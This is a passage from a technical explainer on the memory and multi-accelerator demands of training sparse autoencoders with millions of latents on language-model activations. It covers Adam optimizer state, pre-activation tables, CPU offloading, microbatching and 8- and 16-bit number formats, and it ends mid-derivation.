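# Memory and multi-accelerator training of sparse autoencoders with millions of latents

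## What a sparse autoencoder is and why it grows so large

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with two weight matrices, trained on the internal activations of another network, usually a large language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary that may hold millions. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code, so that a reader can tell from the active directions what the language model represents at that point in the text. An SAE with millions of directions can have about as many parameters as the language model itself, and together with their gradients and optimizer data, these parameters don't fit in the memory of a single GPU or TPU.

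A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of d numbers for each token from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream. Its width d is typically a few thousand, far smaller than the number of concepts a model seems to handle. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as its own direction and that these directions overlap slightly. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) based their study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on this hypothesis. Cammarata disputes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread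 the classic evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly.

### Encoder, decoder and latents

Take an activation vector x of length d and an SAE with n hidden units. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, OpenAI's study of the method, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

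where W_enc has n rows and d columns, W_dec has d rows and n columns, and the b terms are small bias vectors. The n numbers inside the brackets are the pre-activations. The activation rule σ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder builds the reconstruction x̂ from the few that survive.

Each hidden unit is called a latent. It has one row of the encoder, which measures how strongly its pattern is present in x, and one column of the decoder, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which describes Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs, uses "latents" for these learned units and "features" for the concepts that the language model itself may use. Anthropic's researchers call both features.

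Each matrix holds nd weights, so the SAE has about 2nd parameters. The biases add only n + d more.

Early SAEs used the ReLU rule, which zeroes negative numbers, and added an L1 penalty on the total size of the active latents. The penalty does produce sparsity, but it also shrinks every active latent toward zero, including those whose size was right. Two newer rules avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations of each token and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives every latent i a learned threshold θᵢ:

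$$\text{JumpReLU}(a_i) = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A toy SAE with d = 4 and n = 8 has 64 weights and is small enough to work by hand. In this example, the biases are zero and each latent's encoder row equals its decoder column. OpenAI and DeepMind both start training with matrices that match this way, but the matrices become different during training. For the activation x = (2.0, 0.9, 1.2, 0.2), with k = 2 and thresholds picked by hand, the eight latents come out as follows.

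| Latent | Direction | Pre-activation | After TopK | Threshold | After JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | −0.24 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0, −1) | −0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
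| 8 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.88 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

TopK keeps latents 2 and 7, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.0, 0.9, 1.2, 0). Only the last coordinate is wrong, and the squared error is 0.04. JumpReLU also keeps latent 1, because 0.2 is above that latent's low threshold, but latent 4 stays off because 0.9 is below its threshold. Adding latent 1 makes the reconstruction exact.

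For a second token with x = (0, 0, 0, 0.5), JumpReLU activates only latent 1 and again reconstructs x exactly. TopK always activates two latents, so it adds latent 8 and overshoots. The thresholds in this example favor JumpReLU. Lieberum's group describes its advantage over the alternatives on real models as slight, and it complicates training. The loss needs a penalty on the number of active latents, and because a threshold acts as a step, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the training code has to approximate one. TopK needs only the reconstruction error. Both remain in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

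JumpReLU can also threshold each latent separately, whereas TopK has to rank all n together. This difference matters when the latents are split across accelerators.

### Why researchers want many latents

The researcher chooses the width n. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that n is distinct from the number of features in the language model, which is unknown. Several lines of evidence favor a larger n.

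Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture. With k fixed at 32, they found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and that adding latents reduces the error more slowly in larger models.

But reconstruction error is a weak guide by itself, and the same group warns against relying on it. A larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach, whether or not its directions mean anything. An infinitely wide dictionary could hold a separate latent for every possible activation, so it would reconstruct each one perfectly with k = 1 without explaining any of them.

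Anthropic has stronger evidence, which concerns concepts directly. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million latents. They then took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared each concept's frequency in the training data with its presence in dictionaries of three sizes. A dictionary was more likely than not to contain a concept if the concept's frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below one over the dictionary's number of working latents. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of around a billion working latents. This extrapolates well beyond any dictionary the group trained, but the rule explains why researchers consider present widths too small.

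Adding latents brings diminishing returns. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. At their largest training budget, explained variance was 65.3% with 16 thousand latents and rose to 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0% as the number of latents doubled three times, so the gain per doubling fell from 2.8 points to 1.7. Each doubling also roughly doubled the number of distinct activations needed for training.

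Another concern is that wide dictionaries merely split features that narrow ones had already found. A single "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. But in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed features, wider dictionaries with suitable sparsity recover a growing set of the most common features and keep those that narrower ones recovered. In their tests on two embedding models (which turn a whole text into one vector), about 70% of the features in an SAE of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072. Whether this holds at tens of millions of latents is an open question. It may also depend on where in the network the activations come from. He's group found that on the outputs of attention layers, a dictionary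 of 65 thousand latents preserved the language model's performance less reliably than one of 16 thousand.

The large published runs reached these widths:

| Latents | Language model | Run |
|---|---|---|
| 131 thousand | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) | Lieberum and colleagues |
| 1 million | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | Lieberum and colleagues |
| 1 million | Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues |
| 16 million | GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues |
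| 34 million | Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues |

The number of latents in a sparse autoencoder can overstate how many are in use, and dead latents take up as much memory as live ones. Both OpenAI and Anthropic count a latent as dead if it has not activated over 10 million tokens. About 65% of Anthropic's 34 million latents were dead at the end of training, which left about 12 million live. Only 7% of OpenAI's 16 million were dead, so the narrower dictionary had more live latents.

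### One training step

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, covers the sequence of operations in that step for any pair of matrices. For an SAE, the batch is a table X with B rows, one per token, and d columns.

The forward pass multiplies X by the encoder to get a B by n table of pre-activations, applies the activation rule to get the sparse table Z, and multiplies Z by the decoder to get the B by d reconstruction. The loss is the squared difference between reconstruction and input, plus any sparsity penalty.

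The backward pass then works out how the loss would change with each weight. Let E be the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction, and let M be a B by n table with a 1 wherever a latent was active and a 0 elsewhere. For TopK, leaving the biases aside, the two gradients are

$$G_{\text{dec}} = E^{\top} Z, \qquad G_{\text{enc}} = \big((E\,W_{\text{dec}}) \odot M\big)^{\top} X$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They have the same shapes as the matrices they belong to, which makes another 2nd numbers. The mask M also explains how latents die. A latent that stays inactive on every token of the batch has a gradient of zero, so the reconstruction error does nothing to bring it back.

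Finally the Adam optimizer updates the weights. For each weight w with gradient g it keeps two running averages, m of the gradient and v of its square, and applies

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \quad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \quad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

with a small correction in the early steps. Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the averages forget, and ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes between weights with large and small gradients, at the price of two extra stored numbers per weight.

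All of this has to sit in the fast memory of the accelerator, a GPU or TPU (Google's equivalent chip), which computes at full speed only on data held there. The textbook's estimate is ten bytes per parameter for 16-bit weights with Adam, which limits a TPU v5p, with its 96 GB, to roughly nine billion parameters before any intermediate results are stored.

### How accelerators combine their results

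When an array is too large for one chip, engineers split it into shards and put each on a different chip, and the chips exchange data over fast links. Two exchange operations matter most for SAEs, and the toy example can illustrate both. Suppose accelerator A holds latents 1 to 4, accelerator B holds latents 5 to 8, and both receive the same x.

A computes the pre-activations 0.2, 2.0, −1.2 and 0.9, and B computes −0.24, −0.2, 1.5 and 0.88. Neither set of four is enough to identify the two largest of the eight. An all-gather gives each accelerator the values held by all the others, so A and B both have the full list and can select latents 2 and 7, which have the largest values.

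Each accelerator then decodes the winning latent it holds. A gets (2.0, 0, 0, 0) from latent 2, and B gets (0, 0.9, 1.2, 0) from latent 7. A sum all-reduce, which NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* defines, adds the arrays entry by entry and gives every device the total. Here the total is the reconstruction, (2.0, 0.9, 1.2, 0). When each accelerator instead has a complete copy of the SAE and half of the tokens, the same operation adds their gradients. If A has (1, 3) for some pair of weights and B has (2, −1), both end up with (3, 2) and make the same update.

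For arrays of equal size, an all-reduce takes about twice as long as an all-gather, according to How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*. On a ring of chips with enough data to keep the links busy, the time depends on the size of the array and the speed of the links, and hardly at all on the number of chips, so it matters a great deal which array is sent. In the toy SAE, the all-gather delivers eight numbers per token and the all-reduce delivers four. With a million latents on Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream is 3,584 numbers wide, the all-gather would deliver 1,048,576 numbers per token and the all-reduce 3,584.

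### Two wide matrices in place of many layers

Language models can also be too large for one accelerator, and engineers have split them across several for years. Their layered structure makes this easier. Gemma 2 9B, for example, has 42 layers with about 200 million parameters in each. Each accelerator can hold a few consecutive layers, and only the d-wide activations need to move between accelerators.

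The million-latent SAE that Lieberum and colleagues trained on the residual stream at layer 20 of that model has about 7.5 billion parameters (2 × 1,048,576 × 3,584), nearly all of them in its encoder and decoder matrices. It resembles the two-matrix feed-forward block found in every transformer layer, but with a much wider hidden layer. How To Scale Your Model gives a typical feed-forward block a hidden layer four times as wide as its input, while the SAE's is 293 times as wide. The SAE can be split by layer only once, between the encoder and the decoder, so any finer division has to split the matrices.

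## What fills accelerator memory during training

An SAE needs several times as much memory during training as it does afterwards. Part of that memory depends only on the number of parameters, and the rest grows with the number of tokens that the accelerator processes at once. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley et al., 2019), a Microsoft study of memory in large-model training, calls these parts model states and residual states. In one of its examples, the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 fill only 3 GB at 16 bits per number, yet a GPU with 32 GB could not train the model with the standard software of the time.

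### Sixteen bytes per parameter

With 32-bit numbers, Adam needs 16 bytes per parameter: four each for the weight, its gradient, and the two running averages m and v, known as the first and second moments. The weight and both moments are persistent state because they must be kept from one step to the next. The gradients exist only between the backward pass and the update, but at their peak they take as much memory as the weights.

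Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its overall length exceeds a limit, so the code needs both matrices' gradients before it can update any weights. Without clipping, it could in principle update one matrix and free its gradient before computing the other's, which would halve peak gradient memory. Gao and colleagues found clipping necessary to keep their GPT-4 runs stable at higher learning rates.

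Large language models usually train in mixed precision, which does the matrix multiplications in 16 bits and the updates in 32. The optimizer needs a second, 32-bit copy of every weight because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. Rajbhandari's group counted the bytes for this case, and later work, including *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), uses their convention.

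| Bytes per parameter | 32-bit training | Mixed precision | Kept between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the multiplications | 4 | 2 | yes |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 0 | 4 | yes |
| First moment | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Second moment | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | no |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** | |
| Averaged copy of the weights, if any | 4 | 4 | yes |

The two totals are equal, but the persistent state is larger in mixed precision, at 14 bytes per parameter against 12 in 32-bit training. The benefits of mixed precision for an SAE are faster multiplication and smaller intermediate results. Google's textbook gives a lower figure of ten bytes because it counts the 16-bit weight and the two moments but not the gradient or the 32-bit copy of the weight.

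### A million latents on Gemma 2 9B

The million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B has 7.5 billion weights. Lieberum and colleagues report using 32-bit precision in all their experiments, so the 32-bit column applies. At four bytes each, the weights fill 30 GB, and the gradients and moments bring the total to 120 GB. Biases and JumpReLU thresholds add about 0.03 GB. The main example in *ZeRO* happens to have the same number of parameters, and its mixed-precision total is also 120 GB.

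Each latent in this SAE has 2d = 7,168 weights and takes up about 115 kB of memory during training. Just under 700,000 latents therefore fill an 80 GB accelerator before it processes any tokens.

The SAE has 81% as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, although it covers the activations at just one of the model's 42 layers. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) lists 918 million embedding parameters and 8.32 billion others for the 9B model, or 9.24 billion in all. At 16 bits per weight, Gemma needs 18.5 GB, less than a sixth of what the SAE takes up, because Gemma only has to run while the SAE has to be trained.

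*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a measurement that provides an incidental check on this arithmetic. The SAEs had 2²⁰ latents and were trained on the narrower Gemma 2 2B. With d = 2,304, such an SAE has 4.83 billion parameters, so two 32-bit moments per parameter should take 36.0 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, 7% more than a GB). One optimizer stored its moments in a compressed 4-bit form but expanded all of them to 32 bits at every update, and peak memory was 36.07 GiB higher than the compressed form would explain.

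### An extra copy of the weights, and a moment that can go

Besides the weights in use, Gao's group kept an exponential moving average of them in all their experiments. After every step the training code applies

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar{w} + 0.001\,w$$

so the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps. It made training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate, and the group describes its cost as low. That is true of the arithmetic, which is tiny next to a forward pass. In memory it adds four bytes per parameter, which raises the total to 20 bytes, or 150 GB for the Gemma example. The average cannot simply replace the current weights either. Training continues from the current weights, and early in a run the average generally performs worse than they do.

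The forward and backward passes never read the average, so it is an easy item to move out of the accelerator into slower memory.

Gemma Scope's training recipe allows a saving of the same size. Lieberum's group set Adam's β₁ to 0, and the update of the first moment becomes

$$m \leftarrow 0 \cdot m + (1 - 0)\,g = g$$

The first moment is then a second copy of the gradient. An optimizer written for this case can leave out that copy and update each weight with g/(√v + ε). That leaves 12 bytes per parameter, or 90 GB in the example.

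With β₁ = 0, an optimizer doesn't need to store the first moment m, but general-purpose software may store it anyway. PyTorch's SparseAdam, for instance, accepts β₁ = 0 but still allocates a full-size first moment. Gao's group at OpenAI used β₁ = 0.9, as did Anthropic's researchers in a recipe published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2025. At 0.9, m averages roughly the last ten gradients, which smooths out some of the noise between batches, and the optimizer has to store it. Gao's group saw no major benefit from tuning β₁ or β₂, which hints that the smoothing matters little for SAEs, though this isn't a direct comparison of 0.9 with 0.

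### Most latents are idle in any one batch

An SAE activates only a few latents per token, so it is natural to expect that training it would need only a few latents' worth of memory. Within a single batch there is something to this. If B tokens activate k latents each, a latent activates Bk/n times on average. OpenAI's batch of 131,072 tokens, with an illustrative k of 32 and n = 2²⁴, gives

$$\frac{Bk}{n} = \frac{131{,}072 \times 32}{16{,}777{,}216} = 0.25$$

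If all latents were equally likely to activate, 22% would do so at least once in the batch. Real latents differ widely in how often they activate, so the actual share is lower. The remaining latents, more than three-quarters of the dictionary, get zero gradient from the reconstruction error. This happens only in wide dictionaries. In Goodfire's main comparison, with 32,768 latents, k = 100 and batches of 4,096 tokens, each latent activated 12.5 times per batch on average.

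But the idle latents change from batch to batch. At 0.25 activations per batch, the average latent would activate about once every four batches, or about 76,000 times over the 40 billion tokens of OpenAI's largest run. Each time, Adam uses the moments from the latent's earlier activations to set the step size. The encoder also uses every latent's weights for every token, because finding the active latents requires computing all n pre-activations. So the accelerator's memory, or other memory that it can access, has to hold the weights and moments for the whole dictionary.

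Standard Adam also takes time to update idle latents. For each parameter, it reads the weight, the gradient and both moments, then writes back the weight and both moments. At 32 bits, that is 28 bytes of memory traffic per parameter, or 210 GB per step for the Gemma example, regardless of how many latents are active.

### Updating only the active latents

PyTorch includes a variant called SparseAdam that skips the idle entries. If a gradient is (0, 5, 0, 0, 9), SparseAdam updates the moments and weights at only the second and fifth positions. Memory traffic then shrinks with the share of active latents, but the optimizer state stays the same size. The code creates both moments at the full size of the parameter because any entry might be active at a later step.

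The gradient is the only parameter-sized item that can shrink. A sparse gradient stores only the rows of active latents and their indices. On the Gemma SAE, 4,096 tokens with 64 active latents each would again give 0.25 activations per latent. The gradient would then fall from 30 GB to less than 7 GB, reducing the total from 120 GB to about 97 GB.

Sparse gradients save memory only if the backward pass produces them in sparse form from the start. An ordinary matrix multiplication allocates memory for a full-size gradient, even though most of its entries are zero. PyTorch's documentation advises against converting such gradients to sparse form afterwards and recommends ordinary Adam instead. SparseAdam is meant for operations such as embedding lookups, which fetch a few rows from a large table and can produce gradients for only those rows.

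*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a library whose decoder works this way. The library is for cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that read the input to one feed-forward block and help predict the outputs of that block and later ones. The decoder uses a PyTorch lookup function to fetch only the directions of the active latents, then adds them up. The lookup was built for speed, and in the paper's tests it was faster than a full multiplication when a token had fewer than about 20 active latents in a dictionary eight times as wide as its input, or fewer than about 100 in one 32 times as wide. More latents are active early in training, so the library starts with full multiplications and switches to the lookup later. The lookup does not remove the memory problem, and the paper still lists parameter count and memory footprint among the reasons these models are demanding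 to train.

SparseAdam also updates weights differently from Adam, which matters when reusing published learning rates. If a latent is active once every 100 steps and one of its weights has the same gradient g each time, the second moment v in standard Adam decays during the idle steps and settles near g²/100, so √v is about a tenth of g. The first moment m decays too, but it keeps moving the weight for a few dozen steps after each activation, and its values over those steps add up to about g. The weight therefore moves by about 10η per activation, where η is the learning rate. In SparseAdam the moments change only when the latent is active, so m settles at g and v at g², and the weight moves by η. More generally, a latent that is active once every s steps moves about √s times as far per activation under standard Adam, as long as s is well below the thousand or so steps over which v averages.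 Switching to SparseAdam would therefore slow down the rarest latents the most, which are the ones wide dictionaries are meant to capture.

With β₁ = 0, skipping idle latents can give the same result as standard Adam. Standard Adam then leaves an idle latent's weights unchanged and multiplies its second moment, v, by β₂ at each step. The code can therefore skip a latent for s steps and multiply v by β₂ˢ when the latent is next active.

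Other optimizers save memory by storing coarser statistics instead of full moments. *Ember* (2026) presents one for token tables, the matrices with one row per vocabulary entry at the input and output of a language model. For a V by D table, the optimizer stores V + D numbers instead of two moments per entry. An SAE's encoder has a similar shape, with one row per latent, and the same scheme would need about 4 MB of state for the encoder in the Gemma example, compared with 30 GB for Adam's two moments. The optimizer still builds a full-size table of denominators during the update, so peak memory falls by less than the stored state does. Rajbhandari's group also cautions that coarser statistics may affect convergence. *Ember*'s experiments on token tables do not show how well such an optimizer would handle latents with very uneven frequencies.

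### Moving the optimizer to host memory

The forward and backward passes do not use Adam's moments, so these can be stored in the host computer's CPU memory, which is usually larger than the accelerator's. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) introduced the best-known version of this technique, and *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes its steps. The CPU copies the latest weights to the GPU, which runs the forward and backward passes and sends gradients back as it produces them. When the backward pass ends, the CPU performs the Adam update in its own memory.

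In mixed precision, CPU memory holds the 32-bit weights and both moments, which take up 12 of the 16 bytes. The GPU holds the 16-bit weights and any gradients it has not yet sent. For the Gemma SAE, this puts 15 GB of weights on the GPU and 90 GB in CPU memory. CPU memory could also hold an averaged copy of the weights without extra transfers, because the CPU already has the 32-bit weights it needs to update the average.

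The price is time. Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperOffload*, point out that the work of the forward and backward passes grows with the batch, while the work of the update depends only on the number of parameters. Offloading is therefore cheap when each update covers many tokens. Their hardware figures allow a rough estimate for the Gemma SAE:

| Per step, 7.5 billion parameters | Older server (NVIDIA DGX-2) | Grace Hopper chip |
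|---|---|---|
| Move 15 GB of gradients out and 15 GB of weights back | 0.9 s at 32 GB/s | 0.03 s at 900 GB/s |
| Move 210 GB through CPU memory for the Adam update | 2.1 s at 100 GB/s | 0.4 s at 500 GB/s |

These are lower limits, since they assume every link runs at its full rated speed. If all multiplications are dense, the forward and backward passes take about six operations per parameter per token. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, that takes about 0.2 seconds at the Hopper GPU's peak speed. Even on the chip with the fast link, the CPU's update would take twice as long as these passes. With OpenAI's batch size of 131,072 tokens, the passes would take about six seconds per step, and the update would add little to that.

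The transfer can only partly overlap with computation, because the CPU cannot start a clipped update until the last gradient arrives, and the GPU cannot start the next step until it has the new weights. When Lian and colleagues trained language models with ZeRO-Offload on Grace Hopper, the GPU was idle for 40 to 50% of each step. Their own system shortens this wait by starting CPU updates before the check on the whole gradient is complete and correcting them afterwards if necessary.

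Sparse kernels, which are GPU routines that skip inactive latents, make the balance between GPU and CPU work worse for SAEs. Gao's group estimates that they reduce the computation by up to a factor of six, so the GPU finishes sooner while the CPU has as much to do as before. Updating only the active latents would help, because the GPU would have to send only their gradients and receive only their new weights.

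### The table of pre-activations

The memory described so far depends only on dictionary size. The B by n table of pre-activations also grows with batch size.

For the Gemma SAE and a batch of 4,096 tokens, this table takes 17 GB in 32-bit precision, while the batch takes 0.06 GB. At OpenAI's scale, with 131,072 tokens and 16.8 million latents, the table has 2.2 trillion entries. It would take 8.8 TB in 32-bit precision or 4.4 TB in 16-bit precision, and no accelerator could hold all of it.

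Sparsity helps with everything computed after the activation rule. OpenAI's sparse kernels store each token's active latents as a short list of indices and values. At k = 32, these lists take about 34 MB for the whole batch. The kernels use them for the decoder's forward pass and most of the backward pass, so they never build another B-by-n table. But the encoder has to compute all the pre-activations before TopK can pick the largest. Gao and colleagues report that after these optimizations, the encoder's forward pass accounted for much of the computation and the pre-activations for much of the memory.

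JumpReLU can require the full table of pre-activations to stay in memory longer than TopK does. TopK's backward pass needs only the latents it selected, but the approximate gradient for JumpReLU's thresholds also depends on pre-activations very close to a threshold, including some just below it. Ordinary JumpReLU training code therefore keeps the full table until the backward pass.

Without sparse kernels, several tables of this size exist at once. In Goodfire's measurements, training 262,144 latents on Gemma 2 2B with 4,096 tokens per step and 32-bit precision throughout used a peak of 49.57 GiB (chanind-goodfire). At sixteen bytes each, the 1.21 billion parameters account for 18 GiB of that. One table of pre-activations takes 4 GiB, so the remaining 31.57 GiB has room for almost eight. A second run at the same width, with 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimizer state, peaked at 22.46 GiB. If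 its gradients were also 16-bit, the remainder again has room for almost eight tables, now of 2 GiB each. The tables probably include the pre-activations before and after rescaling, the version with most entries set to zero, and the gradients of each.

Small mistakes can waste a lot of memory when tensors are this large. An earlier version of the second run peaked at 42.72 GiB. The code kept a few small vectors, such as a bias, in 32 bits for numerical safety, and combining one of them with the 16-bit table produced a 32-bit table. Converting the vectors to 16 bits before that point cut peak memory almost in half.

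The count of eight tables shows when the batch takes more memory than the dictionary. In 32-bit precision, the weights, gradients and moments take 16 × 2nd = 32nd bytes, and c tables take 4cBn bytes. The two are equal when

$$B = \frac{8d}{c}$$

Widening the dictionary doesn't change the ratio between its memory and that of the tables, because both grow in proportion to the number of latents. At d = 3,584, the two are equal when the batch has 28,672 tokens with one table, or 3,584 tokens with eight. Gemma Scope's batch of 4,096 is just above the eight-table figure. At that batch size, code that used memory as heavily as Goodfire's 32-bit run would need 137 GB for the tables and another 120 GB for weights, gradients and moments.

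Training can also run out of memory while some is still free, because the free space is split into pieces too small for the next tensor. Rajbhandari's group saw this happen with over 30% of memory free in extreme cases. SAEs are especially vulnerable because a single 17 GB table needs one contiguous block.

### Smaller microbatches

The temporary part is also easier to reduce. The training code can cut a batch into microbatches, run the forward and backward passes on one at a time, and add up the gradients before a single Adam update. For TopK and JumpReLU, the sum equals the gradient of the whole batch, apart from rounding, because each token's active latents don't depend on the other tokens. EleutherAI's SAE library, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, has a setting for this. One of its example commands accumulates gradients over eight minibatches and splits each of them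 in two before the encoder. According to the documentation, this saves "a lot of memory".

For the Gemma SAE with a batch of 4,096 tokens in 32-bit precision, and assuming eight tables, the amounts are as follows.

| Tokens per microbatch | Eight tables | Weights, gradients and moments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 137 GB | 120 GB | 258 GB |
| 1,024 | 34 GB | 120 GB | 155 GB |
| 256 | 9 GB | 120 GB | 129 GB |

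Splitting the tokens is not exact for BatchTopK, which Goodfire uses in its main runs. BatchTopK keeps the Bk largest pre-activations across the whole batch of B tokens rather than k for each token, so splitting the tokens changes which pre-activations are compared with each other. Goodfire's code instead processes the latents in blocks and recomputes intermediate results when it needs them, so it still selects from the whole batch.

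Very small microbatches also slow training down. The accelerator has to read every weight from memory again for each microbatch, so its arithmetic units are idle for more of the time when a microbatch has fewer tokens. The Hopper GPU in Lian's hardware figures can perform about 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Multiplying by 16-bit weights takes one operation per byte of weights for each token, so a microbatch needs at least 250 tokens to keep the GPU busy. In practice it needs more, because the GPU also has to read and rewrite the 30 GB of accumulated gradients for every microbatch.

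## Fitting a million latents on one accelerator

Microbatches reduce the memory needed for pre-activations but not for the weights, gradients and moments, which nearly fill an 80 GB accelerator on their own for a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces the memory for all four. The Goodfire study behind several of the measurements above tested how few bits could be used before the SAE got worse, and its final setup fit the training of 1,048,576 latents on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU.

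chanind-goodfire trained SAEs on the residual stream at one layer each of two small models: layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304) and layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B (d = 2,048). In the main comparison, each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 500 million tokens, or about 122,000 steps. Eleven recipes differed only in how many bits they used for the weights, the matrix multiplications and Adam's two moments. The main chart of errors averages three random seeds for six of the recipes and shows a single run for the other five, although the appendix lists three seeds for all of them.

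### Numbers in 16 and 8 bits

A bf16 number has 16 bits and covers almost the same range as a 32-bit float, but it is much coarser, with only 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The 8-bit formats, called fp8, are coarser still. According to the blog post *the state of fp8 training* (2025), one has eight values per doubling and a maximum of 448, and the other has four values per doubling and a maximum of 57,344.

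An int8 number is a whole number, typically from −127 to 127, so representing other values requires a scale. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (2021) introduced the usual way of storing Adam's moments in 8 bits. The optimizer computes its update in 32 bits, splits each moment into blocks, divides each block by its largest absolute value and stores the results in 8 bits. An outlier then reduces precision only within its own block.

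Multiplying in fp8 is a separate choice from storing in fp8. PyTorch's torchao library, which Goodfire used, converts both inputs to fp8 just before each multiplication and returns a bf16 result. The stored weights stay in bf16, so fp8 multiplication can save time but not memory. At a million latents with int8 moments, it left peak memory unchanged at 45.54 GiB and made each step about 5% slower.

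### An update that rounding erases

In bf16, the next value above 0.5 is 0.50390625, a gap of about 0.0039. Goodfire's learning rate was 0.0003, which is roughly how far Adam moves a weight in one step when its gradients are consistent from step to step. Such a step would take a weight from 0.5 to 0.5003, but ordinary rounding to the nearest value returns it to 0.5, and the same happens at every later step.

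Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Here it rounds up with probability 0.0003 / 0.00390625, or 7.7%.

| | After one step | After 100 steps in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.5003 | 0.53 |
| Nearest rounding to bf16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stochastic rounding to bf16 | 0.5, or 0.5039 with probability 7.7% | 0.53 on average |

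*Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) calls the failure in the middle row "stagnation". As a rule of thumb, nearest rounding to bf16 discards any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning case in which the trainer kept 32-bit weights but generated text with a bf16 copy. The copy was effectively frozen for about the first 20 steps, even though the 32-bit weights were changing.

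SAE weights are usually smaller than 0.5, and bf16 values are closer together at smaller magnitudes. A unit-length direction in 2,304 dimensions has typical entries of about 1/48, or 0.02. Near 0.02, bf16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a full step of 0.0003 still changes the weight. Updates start to be lost to rounding when they shrink to about 0.00006, half that gap, which can happen late in training as the learning rate decays.

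### Why the moments are harder to compress than the weights

The second moment v has a bigger problem because, with β₂ = 0.999, it falls by at most 0.1% per step, and the gaps between values in 8-bit formats are much wider than that. Suppose the largest v in a block stays at 1, and another entry is stored as 64/127, or 0.504. If the second entry's gradient drops to zero, its v should fall to 0.5034, but an evenly spaced int8 grid rounds that back to 0.504. After 1,000 such steps, v should be 0.185 but is still stored as 0.504. A large gradient can push v up, but v may never come down again, and because Adam divides by √v, the weight then moves too slowly. Practical 8-bit formats place more of their values near zero, but a 0.1% change is too small for those as well.

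Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BReD*, give the general form of this argument. If e is the accumulated error in a stored moment and ε is the new rounding error at each step, then

$$e_{t+1} = \beta\, e_t + \epsilon_{t+1}$$

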